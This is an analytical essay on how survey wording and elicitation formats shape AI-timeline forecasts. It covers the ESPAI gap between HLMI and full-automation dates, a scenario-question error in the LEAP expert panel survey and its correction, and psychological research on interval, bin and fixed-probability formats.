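Two forecasters can share a median, the year that would appear in a headline, and still disagree widely about the chance that transformative AI comes much later or never. The invented forecaster reaches 50% in 2046 and 80% in 2076. Someone else might also give 50% to arrival by 2046 but the other 50% to "never", perhaps because she thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail for good.

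Without its condition, the LEAP forecast gives 20% each to the years up to 2039, 2040–2050, 2051–2065, 2066–2099, and "2100 or later, or never". The median falls in 2051–2065, but a government that prepared only for AGI in those years would have an 80% chance of preparing for the wrong period.

A planner who sees all five can hedge. The 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 is high enough to justify having emergency rules ready well before then, but it also leaves an 80% chance that a research institute that needs until 2039 to produce results would still be in time. The median year alone doesn't give either probability. The public may also lose trust in forecasters if it treats the median as a deadline, because a median of 2058 leaves about a 50% chance that 2058 will pass without AGI.

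Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of the median. His summary of the 2023 ESPAI, which combines HLMI and FAOL, gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The corresponding LEAP dates for AGI are 2039 and the end of 2099. Neither pair includes the probability of "never", which a forecaster has to report separately.

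## Why do similar descriptions of the milestone give dates decades apart?

Adamczewski's dates of 2048 and 2103 combine researchers' answers to two ESPAI questions, one about HLMI and one about FAOL. The two milestones have nearly the same definition, but in the 2023 round the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years later.

A consistent forecaster would change her date if a new description changed the event she was forecasting, but not if it only reworded the same event. We can sometimes use logic to tell which has happened. For example, a machine that can do every task can also do 90% of tasks, so the 90% milestone can't arrive later than the 100% milestone. A forecaster who gives it a later date has made a mistake or read the question in an unexpected way.

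A large change in a milestone's meaning doesn't always change its date much. Zhang and colleagues set a much lower bar than ESPAI, 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. They abbreviate both milestones as HLMI, but write out "human-level" or "high-level" to distinguish them when comparing the two. In a list of earlier forecasts, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a 50% date of 2060 for the lower bar and 2061 for the 2016 ESPAI milestone. The surveys were three years apart and most of the respondents were different, so the comparison is loose. Still, this one-year difference is far smaller than the 69-year difference between two descriptions that seem to mean nearly the same thing.

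### Two milestones that should nearly coincide

The gap has appeared in all four rounds of ESPAI:

| Round | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was narrower in the latest round than in any earlier one, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. The forecast wait for FAOL is now a larger multiple of the wait for HLMI than it was in 2016.

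Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former AI Impacts employee writes that Grace originally meant "task" to be this general. The HLMI date should then be slightly later than the FAOL date, but the forecasts put it much earlier.

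The gap also appears when respondents consider single occupations. In 2023, the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were later than those for any of the 39 narrower tasks in the survey. One of those tasks, solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, had a later date than HLMI. As a group, respondents therefore expected machines to be able to do every task before they could do a surgeon's job.

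The gap also appears in the raw fixed-probabilities medians of 20 and 70 years, so the fitted curves didn't create it. But the average FAOL curve passes 50% in 2116 largely because the sample is divided, and few respondents may themselves put the chance at 50% in that year. Adamczewski found that by 2080 and 2100 the individual FAOL curves form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%, while the HLMI curves show no such split. Some of the FAOL split may come from extrapolation, since the fixed-years questions stopped at 2073.

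ESPAI respondents also estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance their own research area had made since they began working in it. When Grace and colleagues projected those rates forward, the median area reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI estimate some support, but a single research area should reach human level before AI can do everything, and a constant rate of progress is a strong assumption.

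### What differs between the two questions

The most obvious difference is that one question says "task" and the other says "occupation". Respondents may think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as including vague responsibilities that nobody would call a task. The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. Respondents may also think of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical. If so, they would be predicting that robots will need more than 50 years to catch up after machines have mastered all mental work, even with that AI to help design them. But some respondents had just given dates for physical tasks, such as folding laundry or wiring a house, which would have reminded them that "task" can include manual work.

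The preceding questions also differ. Before the FAOL question, respondents date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name and date an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, so a respondent who answers "80 years" for that occupation must answer at least 80 for FAOL to be consistent. Before the HLMI question, respondents date four of the 39 tasks, but they aren't asked for the hardest task they can think of. In 2023, the sample expected 33 of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. If each respondent's four tasks were chosen at random, about half of the respondents saw only tasks from that group.

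Thinking about hard cases could make forecasts more accurate as well as later. Suppose ten difficult occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some date, and the chances are independent. The chance that all ten are automatable by then is 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). People who consider "everything" as a whole can easily overlook this. The same arithmetic applies to tasks, but HLMI respondents may have had less reason to think of it.

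The instruction to assume undisturbed science, which appears only in the HLMI question, can't explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If both groups had the same beliefs and the instruction were the only difference, FAOL respondents would have to assign a probability of about 93% (1 − 2/30) to a disruption that prevents the milestone. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* adds that COVID didn't set AI back by decades, and that probably few respondents read the wording closely enough for the instruction to matter.

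Some respondents may have forecast adoption when they read "full automation of labor", although both questions tell them to consider only feasibility. They would then be predicting that people will keep their jobs for more than 50 years after machines can do the work better and more cheaply. That isn't an absurd prediction, but it doesn't answer the question they were asked. A commenter on the same post suspects that some respondents resist the idea of full automation because it would include managers and political leaders, and so put AI in charge. But "every task" also includes the decisions those people make, so this explains the gap only if the word "occupation" makes respondents think of leaders more readily than "task" does.

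### What random assignment has and hasn't isolated

AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to answer about either HLMI or FAOL, so the gap comes from the questions and not from who answered them. The FAOL question had 774 answers in 2023, fewer than half as many as the HLMI question.

But the experiment compares two whole sets of questions. The FAOL group saw a different word, different examples and no instruction about science, and no published experiment has changed only one of these. Bouchard, whose criticism of another AI survey is discussed below, attributes the 69 years essentially to changing "tasks" to "occupations". That is possible, but the data don't separate the effect of that change from the effects of the others. Portfolio reports that the survey team still couldn't explain the gap after the latest round.

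An analyst could partly test this with existing data. Respondents saw different tasks before the HLMI question, so the analyst could check whether those who saw harder tasks gave later HLMI dates. The former AI Impacts employee proposes this comparison and also suggests asking the same people both questions. If the examples do affect people's answers, that wouldn't show which set of examples leads to the better forecast.

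Other writers can easily lose the distinction between meaning and wording when they summarise the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the way a question is put changes the answer. But it describes HLMI in nearly the same words as Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition, as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A long gap between reaching that level and automating every occupation would be reasonable, so the gap is puzzling only under ESPAI's actual definition.

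### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The first LEAP survey raised a different problem, because its answers were reported as if they had been given to another question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the panel, includes a forecast about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

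LEAP panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert forecast 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The report presented these shares as probabilities, so experts appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the report had dropped the words "best matching", so readers couldn't tell that a scenario only had to fit better than the other two. Bouchard also objected that the report had turned a forecast of votes into a probability, and that there was no fourth option for progress slower than the slow scenario. Bouchard considers the slow scenario very optimistic already. Metaculus users, for example, didn't expect a reliable general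 household robot until mid-2032.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal developed the second objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). A survey can ask for the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, or the share of panelists who will choose it. According to titotal, LEAP asked for the share, but a footnote described the question as being about the most common choice, and the main text reported the result as the probability of rapid progress.

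The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice. If she is certain that 30% will choose "rapid", 50% "moderate" and 20% "slow", she would forecast a share of 30% for "rapid" but a zero probability that it will be the most common choice. Bouchard compares this to an election forecast, in which a predicted vote share of 55% doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning.

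### Why an expected share of 23% isn't a 23% probability

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share b to choose it if progress isn't. Then:

expected share = pa + (1 − p)b

To find her probability from the share she reports, rearrange this to p = (share − b)/(a − b). A reported share of 23% could come from experts with very different beliefs:

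| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The report's original wording would have been right if every expert expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, as in the first row. Otherwise, it could be right only if the two kinds of error cancelled out. The panel is unlikely to be unanimous, because the scenarios are so long and varied that AI could match one part of the slow scenario and another part of the rapid one.

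The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to split as in the second row. She thinks there is a 23% chance that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that 10% will. Her best answer is 28%, the mean of her forecast, if the score penalises the square of the error, as titotal says LEAP's does, but it would be 10%, the median, if the score penalised the absolute error.

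Few panelists probably worked this out. The question and its scenarios run to three and a half pages and don't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. If others misread it in different ways, the average of 23% mixes answers to several questions, and the formula can't recover what the panel believed.

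The same caution applies to other surveys with scenarios. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists in another survey gave a 47% probability to moderate progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress. Before comparing that 14% with LEAP's 23%, readers should check whether the economists were forecasting progress itself or how people would vote on it.

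### The institute's reply and its correction

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied under Bouchard's post, stressing that his reply wasn't an official position. He accepted that the report needed the words "best matching". He defended asking how the panel would vote because the institute can score those forecasts. Even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid, anyone can count the panel's votes, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasters and compare groups.

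Ezra Karger, also at the institute, gave titotal another reason for asking panelists to predict the panel's answers. Suppose a stubborn panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens. His own view is of little use, but he may still predict his colleagues' views well, which the institute can reward. titotal thinks a single question can't separate a panelist's own view from his prediction of the panel. A forecast that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks panelists will answer at random. titotal would first ask for the panelist's own probability, then add a question about the panel that the institute can score.

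The incentive argument justifies asking about the panel, but not reporting the answer as a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute seems to have accepted this. By 2 December 2025, it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. The error concerned one of 18 questions, though one of the few about AI progress in general.

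The objection about the missing fourth option is harder to settle. Murphy argued that "best matching" already allows for slower progress, because someone who expects AI to stagnate can still choose "slow" as the closest of the three. He also noted that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, pointed out that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, which suggests they didn't see it as an implausibly high minimum.

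Bouchard rightly answered that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. Experiments with bins do give a reason to expect some effect. An even split across three options gives the slowest option 33%. If a fourth, even slower option were added, an even split would give the two slowest options a combined 50%. Adding a "less than slow" option would probably have moved some of the forecast towards slower progress, although nobody has tested this on LEAP's panel.

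LEAP avoided part of the problem in 2026 by asking for the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The answer is a real probability, though it still depends on the panel's judgment. Suppose an expert gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving by some date, and thinks the panel has a 5% chance of being wrong whether or not it has arrived. She should report 81.5%, which is close to her belief. If she gives AGI only a 2% chance of arriving by an early date, she should report 6.8%, more than three times what she believes. Forecasts about a panel's opinion are therefore least reliable when the milestone is unlikely.

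### What the same forecasters said in a tournament and a survey

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (the XPT in Hadshar's title), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so it was also about an opinion, in this case one person's. A survey after the tournament included a direct question about AGI. The table gives the median answers, and its tournament rows include only people who also took the later survey.

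| Forecast | When asked | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Tournament | 21% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Tournament | 74.9% | 86% |
| AGI by 2070 | Later survey | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Later survey | 3.8% | 16% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | Tournament | 2.75% | 16.9% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | Later survey | 3% | 10% |

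Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' first two answers gives about 43% for 2070, but they gave only 13% when the survey asked about AGI directly. The experts gave a higher probability to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists than to AGI itself by 2070, so comparing their answers requires no interpolation.

Part of the gap may be a correct response to a change in meaning. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Bostrom might say AGI had arrived well before that. The definition also matters for the tournament's question about "advanced AI", where the superforecasters' 50% date was 2060. That system only had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

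The tournament and the survey also differed in other ways. The tournament rewarded accuracy and good explanations, and its forecasters discussed the questions in teams. The survey had no such rewards or team discussions. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out during that time, which should have raised the probabilities if it had any effect. Most of the survey answers came from people who had not forecast the earlier question about Bostrom, since 78 superforecasters answered the survey and only 26 to 31 had answered that question.

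The growth question helps separate these causes because its meaning stayed the same. Both times, forecasters estimated the probability that world output in any year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%, so the new setting alone probably doesn't explain their much lower AGI forecast. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only 10 experts had answered in the tournament, compared with 58 in the survey.

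The survey also contains a contradiction that differences in definition can't explain, because it defined transformative AI as the same growth in output that it asked about in another question. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070 but gave the growth only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. If each person had given the longer period at least as high a probability, the medians would have followed the same order, so some people must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made them think of a way such growth could happen, while the growth question made them think of the historical record.

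The survey's last comparison asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, instead of asking for a probability. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years", which meant by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can explain little of these differences. Some respondents may have agreed because AGI seemed plausible to them, even if they didn't think it more likely than not.

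## Which format gives the more accurate forecasts?

A survey format is *faithful* if it reports what forecasters believe, and *accurate* if the dates it produces turn out to be right. When the two ESPAI formats gave forecasts of 34 and 17 years until HLMI, at least one of them was unfaithful. A faithful format can still be inaccurate because it reproduces any mistakes in forecasters' beliefs, which an unfaithful format can cancel by luck.

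### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions that have *resolved*, meaning the answer is now known. One test is *calibration*, which is whether events that a forecaster considers 30% likely, for example, happen about 30% of the time. If she gives 90% intervals instead, 90% of them should contain the true value. The share that do is her *hit rate*.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she believes. *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* (Han and Budescu, 2019) describes the Brier score as the most common such rule for probabilities. For a yes-or-no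 question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by a given year. She could report 30%, or she could report 50%:

| Report | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
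| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving gets a better expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting 30% (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21) than by reporting 50% (0.25). But if the milestone does arrive, the 50% forecast scores better, so a single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was wiser.

With many questions, the comparison depends on how many of the milestones arrive on time. Suppose one format always gives probability a, another always gives a higher probability, b, and a share f of the milestones arrive on time. The average scores are f − 2fa + a² and f − 2fb + b², so the higher forecasts score better whenever f is above (a + b)/2. With forecasts of 30% and 50%, the second format scores better if more than 40% of the milestones arrive on time.

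Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so forecasts of it can't show which format is more accurate. Analysts can already score any probabilities people gave for years that have passed, but each of those years makes the format with earlier dates look less accurate. If transformative AI arrives next year, the same format will look more accurate. Even then, thousands of forecasts would be scored against a single outcome. Researchers therefore have to test formats on other questions and judge how far the results apply to AI.

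### Stated intervals are usually too narrow

One of the best-known findings about question formats is that people are more accurate when they judge the probability of a given interval than when they come up with the interval themselves. When people are asked for intervals that they are 90% sure contain the answer, their intervals usually contain it much less than 90% of the time.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) tested this on 40 students using the populations of 188 countries. Half of the students stated intervals that they were 50%, 75% or 100% sure contained a country's population. The other half saw the same intervals and judged how likely each was to contain the right number. The second group's probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average, and the first group was significantly more overconfident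 (p = 0.004). When the second group then stated their own intervals, they became about as overconfident as the first. *Subjective probability intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found in two later experiments that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals.

Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to how few examples people can recall. Suppose someone remembers the populations of three Asian countries and is certain that Burma's lies between the smallest and the largest. If Burma is like a fourth country picked at random, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth by population, so it falls inside her range only half the time. With n examples, the probability is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is still only 75% with seven.

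Another person who sees her range can recall a few countries and work out what proportion fall inside it. His answer may be too high or too low, but it will be about right on average. People can therefore use their memories in the same way for both questions and still be far more overconfident when they give a range than when they judge one.

Forecasters can't remember earlier arrivals of transformative AI, but they may imagine a few scenarios and use the earliest and latest as limits. Their 10% and 90% dates would then be too close together. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median 10% and 90% dates for HLMI were 5 and 50 years ahead. The finding suggests that arrival within 5 years and a wait of more than 50 years each have a more than 10% chance.

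The ESPAI respondents who were given fixed years match only half of this prediction. They gave more probability to long waits than the fixed-probabilities group did, but less to short ones. Narrow intervals could therefore explain some of the gap between the formats at distant dates, but not the gap within the first ten years. Narrow intervals also don't show where the median should be, because an interval can be too narrow whether its median is too early, too late or exactly right.

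Not every study finds the difference. Han and Budescu describe an earlier experiment by Budescu and Du, in which 63 accounting students saw a year of prices for 40 unnamed shares. Each student judged the probability that a share would later cost more than $20 and gave 50%, 70% and 90% intervals for its price. The students' judgments were about equally well calibrated in the two formats. Their 50% intervals were too wide, their 70% intervals about right and their 90% intervals too narrow.

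The students in that experiment stated several intervals for each share, so they could compare their answers and widen the interval as the required confidence rose. People who state only one interval tend to make it about as wide for 50% confidence as for 80%. ESPAI respondents given fixed probabilities name three dates, so they may also avoid this error by comparing their answers.

### Filling in every bin

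Instead of asking for intervals, a survey can have people divide 100% probability among bins that cover the whole range. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) compared this method with stated 90% intervals in three experiments. They calculated each person's 90% interval from the bins by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighbours until the total reached 90%.

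| What participants estimated | Participants | Hit rate, stated intervals | Hit rate, bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature a month later | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature a month later | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| The years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The bins did better every time, but mainly because they gave wider intervals. The middle of the interval was not significantly closer to the truth in any of the experiments. If the same is true of AI dates, bins would give a better idea of how uncertain the date is without improving the median.

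The presidents experiment is the most similar to a survey about AI, because participants divided their probability among ten decades from 1900 to 1999. But a hit rate can mislead. In this experiment, someone who knew nothing and gave each decade 10% would have had an interval 90 years wide and a hit rate of about 90%, which is better than the participants' rate.

A proper scoring rule for intervals penalises both width and misses. Under the rule Han and Budescu give, a 90% interval for a year loses 0.05 points for each year of width, plus 1 point for each year by which the true value falls outside it. The average interval was 36 years wide with bins and 18 years wide when participants stated it, so bins lost about 0.9 points more for width. However, intervals from bins missed the true value 23% of the time, compared with 46% for stated intervals. If the average miss was the same size in both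 formats, bins would score better as long as that size was more than 4 years. It probably was, so the advantage of bins seems to be more than just wider intervals containing the true value more often.

The two temperature experiments may have favoured the bins. In the Washington experiment, all the scales had their midpoint at about 34°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F, so drifting towards the middle of the scale would have moved a participant towards the right answer. The designers knew roughly what the weather would be like, but nobody designing a survey on transformative AI knows where the middle of the scale should be.

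These experiments also show that it would be hard to correct stated intervals with a formula. Two nearly identical questions about the weather gave hit rates of 74% and 29%, so a correction based on the first would have widened the intervals far too little for the second. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), an online discussion of the problem, the psychologist Jon Baron argues that no mathematical fix works consistently.

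Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, dispute that bins make people less confident. Participants may feel obliged to put something in every bin, even those they consider impossible, which would widen the calculated intervals without changing how confident participants are. To avoid this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in eight bins, some stated a 90% interval, and some did neither. All of them then said how likely their prediction was to be within 5 points of the result, and chose whether to bet on it.

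In ten preregistered studies, Hu and Simmons found that filling in bins usually raised people's confidence and sometimes had no effect. They had expected it to lower confidence, and they think dividing up the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to reproduce Haran and colleagues' finding that people stated wider intervals after filling in bins.

Both results can be true. People may give wider intervals when they use bins without being any less confident, because the layout pulls their answers towards an equal probability for each bin. Since most people's intervals are too narrow, this distortion would make their forecasts better calibrated, and so more accurate than stated intervals, without reflecting their beliefs any more faithfully.

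### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

Few studies directly compare the two formats ESPAI uses. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) did so with a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured section of known size. Participants compared the chance that the wheel would land on the colour with the chance that a quantity would fall below some value. In one method, the experimenters fixed the value and changed the size of the coloured section, and the other did the reverse. With dates, the first would mean adjusting the coloured section until landing on it seemed as likely as transformative AI arriving by 2040, and the second would mean adjusting the year instead.

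Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage. The answers were more accurate and contradicted each other less often. Participants were slightly faster, and most preferred this method. This slightly favours fixed years, the ESPAI format that gives later dates. But ESPAI respondents type numbers without a wheel to guide them, so they may make different mistakes.

A much larger study favours fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 1,147 people in five surveys, reported in a 2024 conference poster, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a date in 2024. In one format, participants divided 100% among five bins, and in the other they gave the values at five quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The bins had fixed boundaries, so the comparison resembles the one between fixed years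 and fixed probabilities, although bins also introduce partition dependence.

| Measure | Bins | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy predictable from the other surveys | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency of accuracy across six questions (Cronbach's alpha, at most 1) | 0.06–0.56 | 0.54–0.76 |

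On all three measures, quantiles are better than bins at identifying good forecasters. Simulations suggest this is because scores from bins depend a lot on luck. Nearly everyone scores well when the outcome falls in the bin most people expected, but when it falls in a surprising one, the best scores go to poor forecasters who happened to put extreme probabilities there.

This is evidence of reliability, not accuracy. If quantiles made everyone's dates ten years too early, the best forecasters could still rank above the worst in every survey, and the correlation could stay high. The average scores in the two formats can't be compared either, because Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each. Han and Budescu point out that this problem affects the whole field. They propose comparing a group's combined forecast with individual forecasts in the same format and reporting, for example,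 that it beats 80% of them. This shows how much each format gains from averaging, but not how accurate the combined forecast is, since it could beat 80% of a set of bad forecasts and still be bad.

Quantiles also confused more people. Some participants gave values that fell as the probabilities rose, or put the highest value in the middle, as if drawing a bell curve. With dates, either mistake would put the 90% year before the 50% year. The later paper of the same title, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, covers 36 questions. It also reports more errors with quantiles and calls for better ways of asking.

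The results from Abbas and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues are compatible, because a format could give slightly less accurate answers on average while separating good forecasters from bad ones more clearly. No published result shows that either format is much more accurate, let alone by enough to choose between estimates of 17 and 34 years.

### The AI milestones of 2016

The 2016 ESPAI seems more relevant because AI has since reached some of its narrower milestones, but a 2023 analysis of its forecasts couldn't show which format was more accurate. The analyst could score only the fixed-probabilities answers. Those respondents had named years, many of which had passed, while the earliest year for which the fixed-years group had given a probability was 2026.

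A reader suggested estimating the missing probabilities by assuming that a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each year if it hasn't already. If someone gave a 40% chance of arrival within ten years, the yearly chance would be about 5%, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6, and the chance within seven years would be about 30%. But AI progress accumulates, so a milestone that is still far off is probably less likely to arrive in the first year than in the tenth. The true figure for seven years could therefore be well under 30%, and a comparison with the other format would partly test this assumption instead of the forecasts.

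The assumption is no longer necessary because the ten years are over. Analysts can now score the fixed-years answers directly and compare them with the probability of arrival by 2026 that the other group's dates imply. No one appears to have published this comparison. It would be useful but weak evidence, because each milestone had so few respondents and the milestones aren't independent. A single advance in language models could have brought several of them forward.

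The scoring formula also shows how such a test could mislead. Suppose the fixed-years group gave every milestone a 50% chance, and the fixed-probabilities group's dates implied a 60% chance for each. The fixed-probabilities group would score better if more than 55% of the milestones had arrived. The result would mostly reflect how fast AI progressed between 2016 and 2026, which doesn't depend on the question format.

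Later rounds of the survey don't reliably show whether the 2016 forecasts were too early or too late. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that the more recent respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about AI progress, because the survey kept asking about tasks that AI may already have achieved, and respondents could only give future dates. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2021, the 2023 forecast had to be later, even if AI had mastered the task on time.

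### Which way have recent forecasts been wrong?

Recent forecasts with known outcomes show a clearer direction. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. Most of the questions in the table are about benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
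|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

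The forecasters were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

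In 2026, the errors were more consistently underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

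The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that an AI system seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters who expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now have been right. Todd chose which forecasts to review and wrote after a year of unusually fast progress, so the collection isn't a random sample. But the errors on capabilities and revenue are so large that a fairer selection would probably show the same pattern.

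### Does this favour the format with earlier dates?

Even if progress has beaten most forecasts, the evidence doesn't support trusting a format more because it gives earlier dates. In ESPAI, the format that gives earlier dates is fixed probabilities, and among bin layouts it is one with many near-term bins.

Neither Epoch AI nor Todd compared formats. Most of the questions they reviewed asked for a score or a sum of money on a fixed date, so we can't tell from them how accurate the same people would have been if asked to name the year of a milestone. The questions also covered at most a couple of years, and forecasters may make different mistakes about a milestone decades away.

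The larger problem is that when AI advances faster than researchers expected, the format that produces earlier dates scores better, whether or not it reflects what they believe. Fixed probabilities would therefore score better than fixed years even if they made the dates earlier than researchers believe. Their better score doesn't show which format measures researchers' beliefs more accurately.

A format can therefore be right because its bias happens to offset another error. Suppose forecasters believe a milestone is 16 years away when it is really 8 years away. One format reports their belief and the other halves it:

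| | What forecasters believe | Faithful format | Format that halves the wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters underestimate progress | 16 years | 16 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Forecasters correct their mistake | 8 years | 8 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The biased format is perfect in the first row and wrong by half in the second, though the format is the same in both. Forecasters do correct such mistakes. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and made forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. By the end of 2025, he had stopped, and his forecasts became more accurate. ESPAI's HLMI date has also moved closer since 2022. If respondents have now caught up with the pace of progress, a format that still shortens their answers will make the dates too early.

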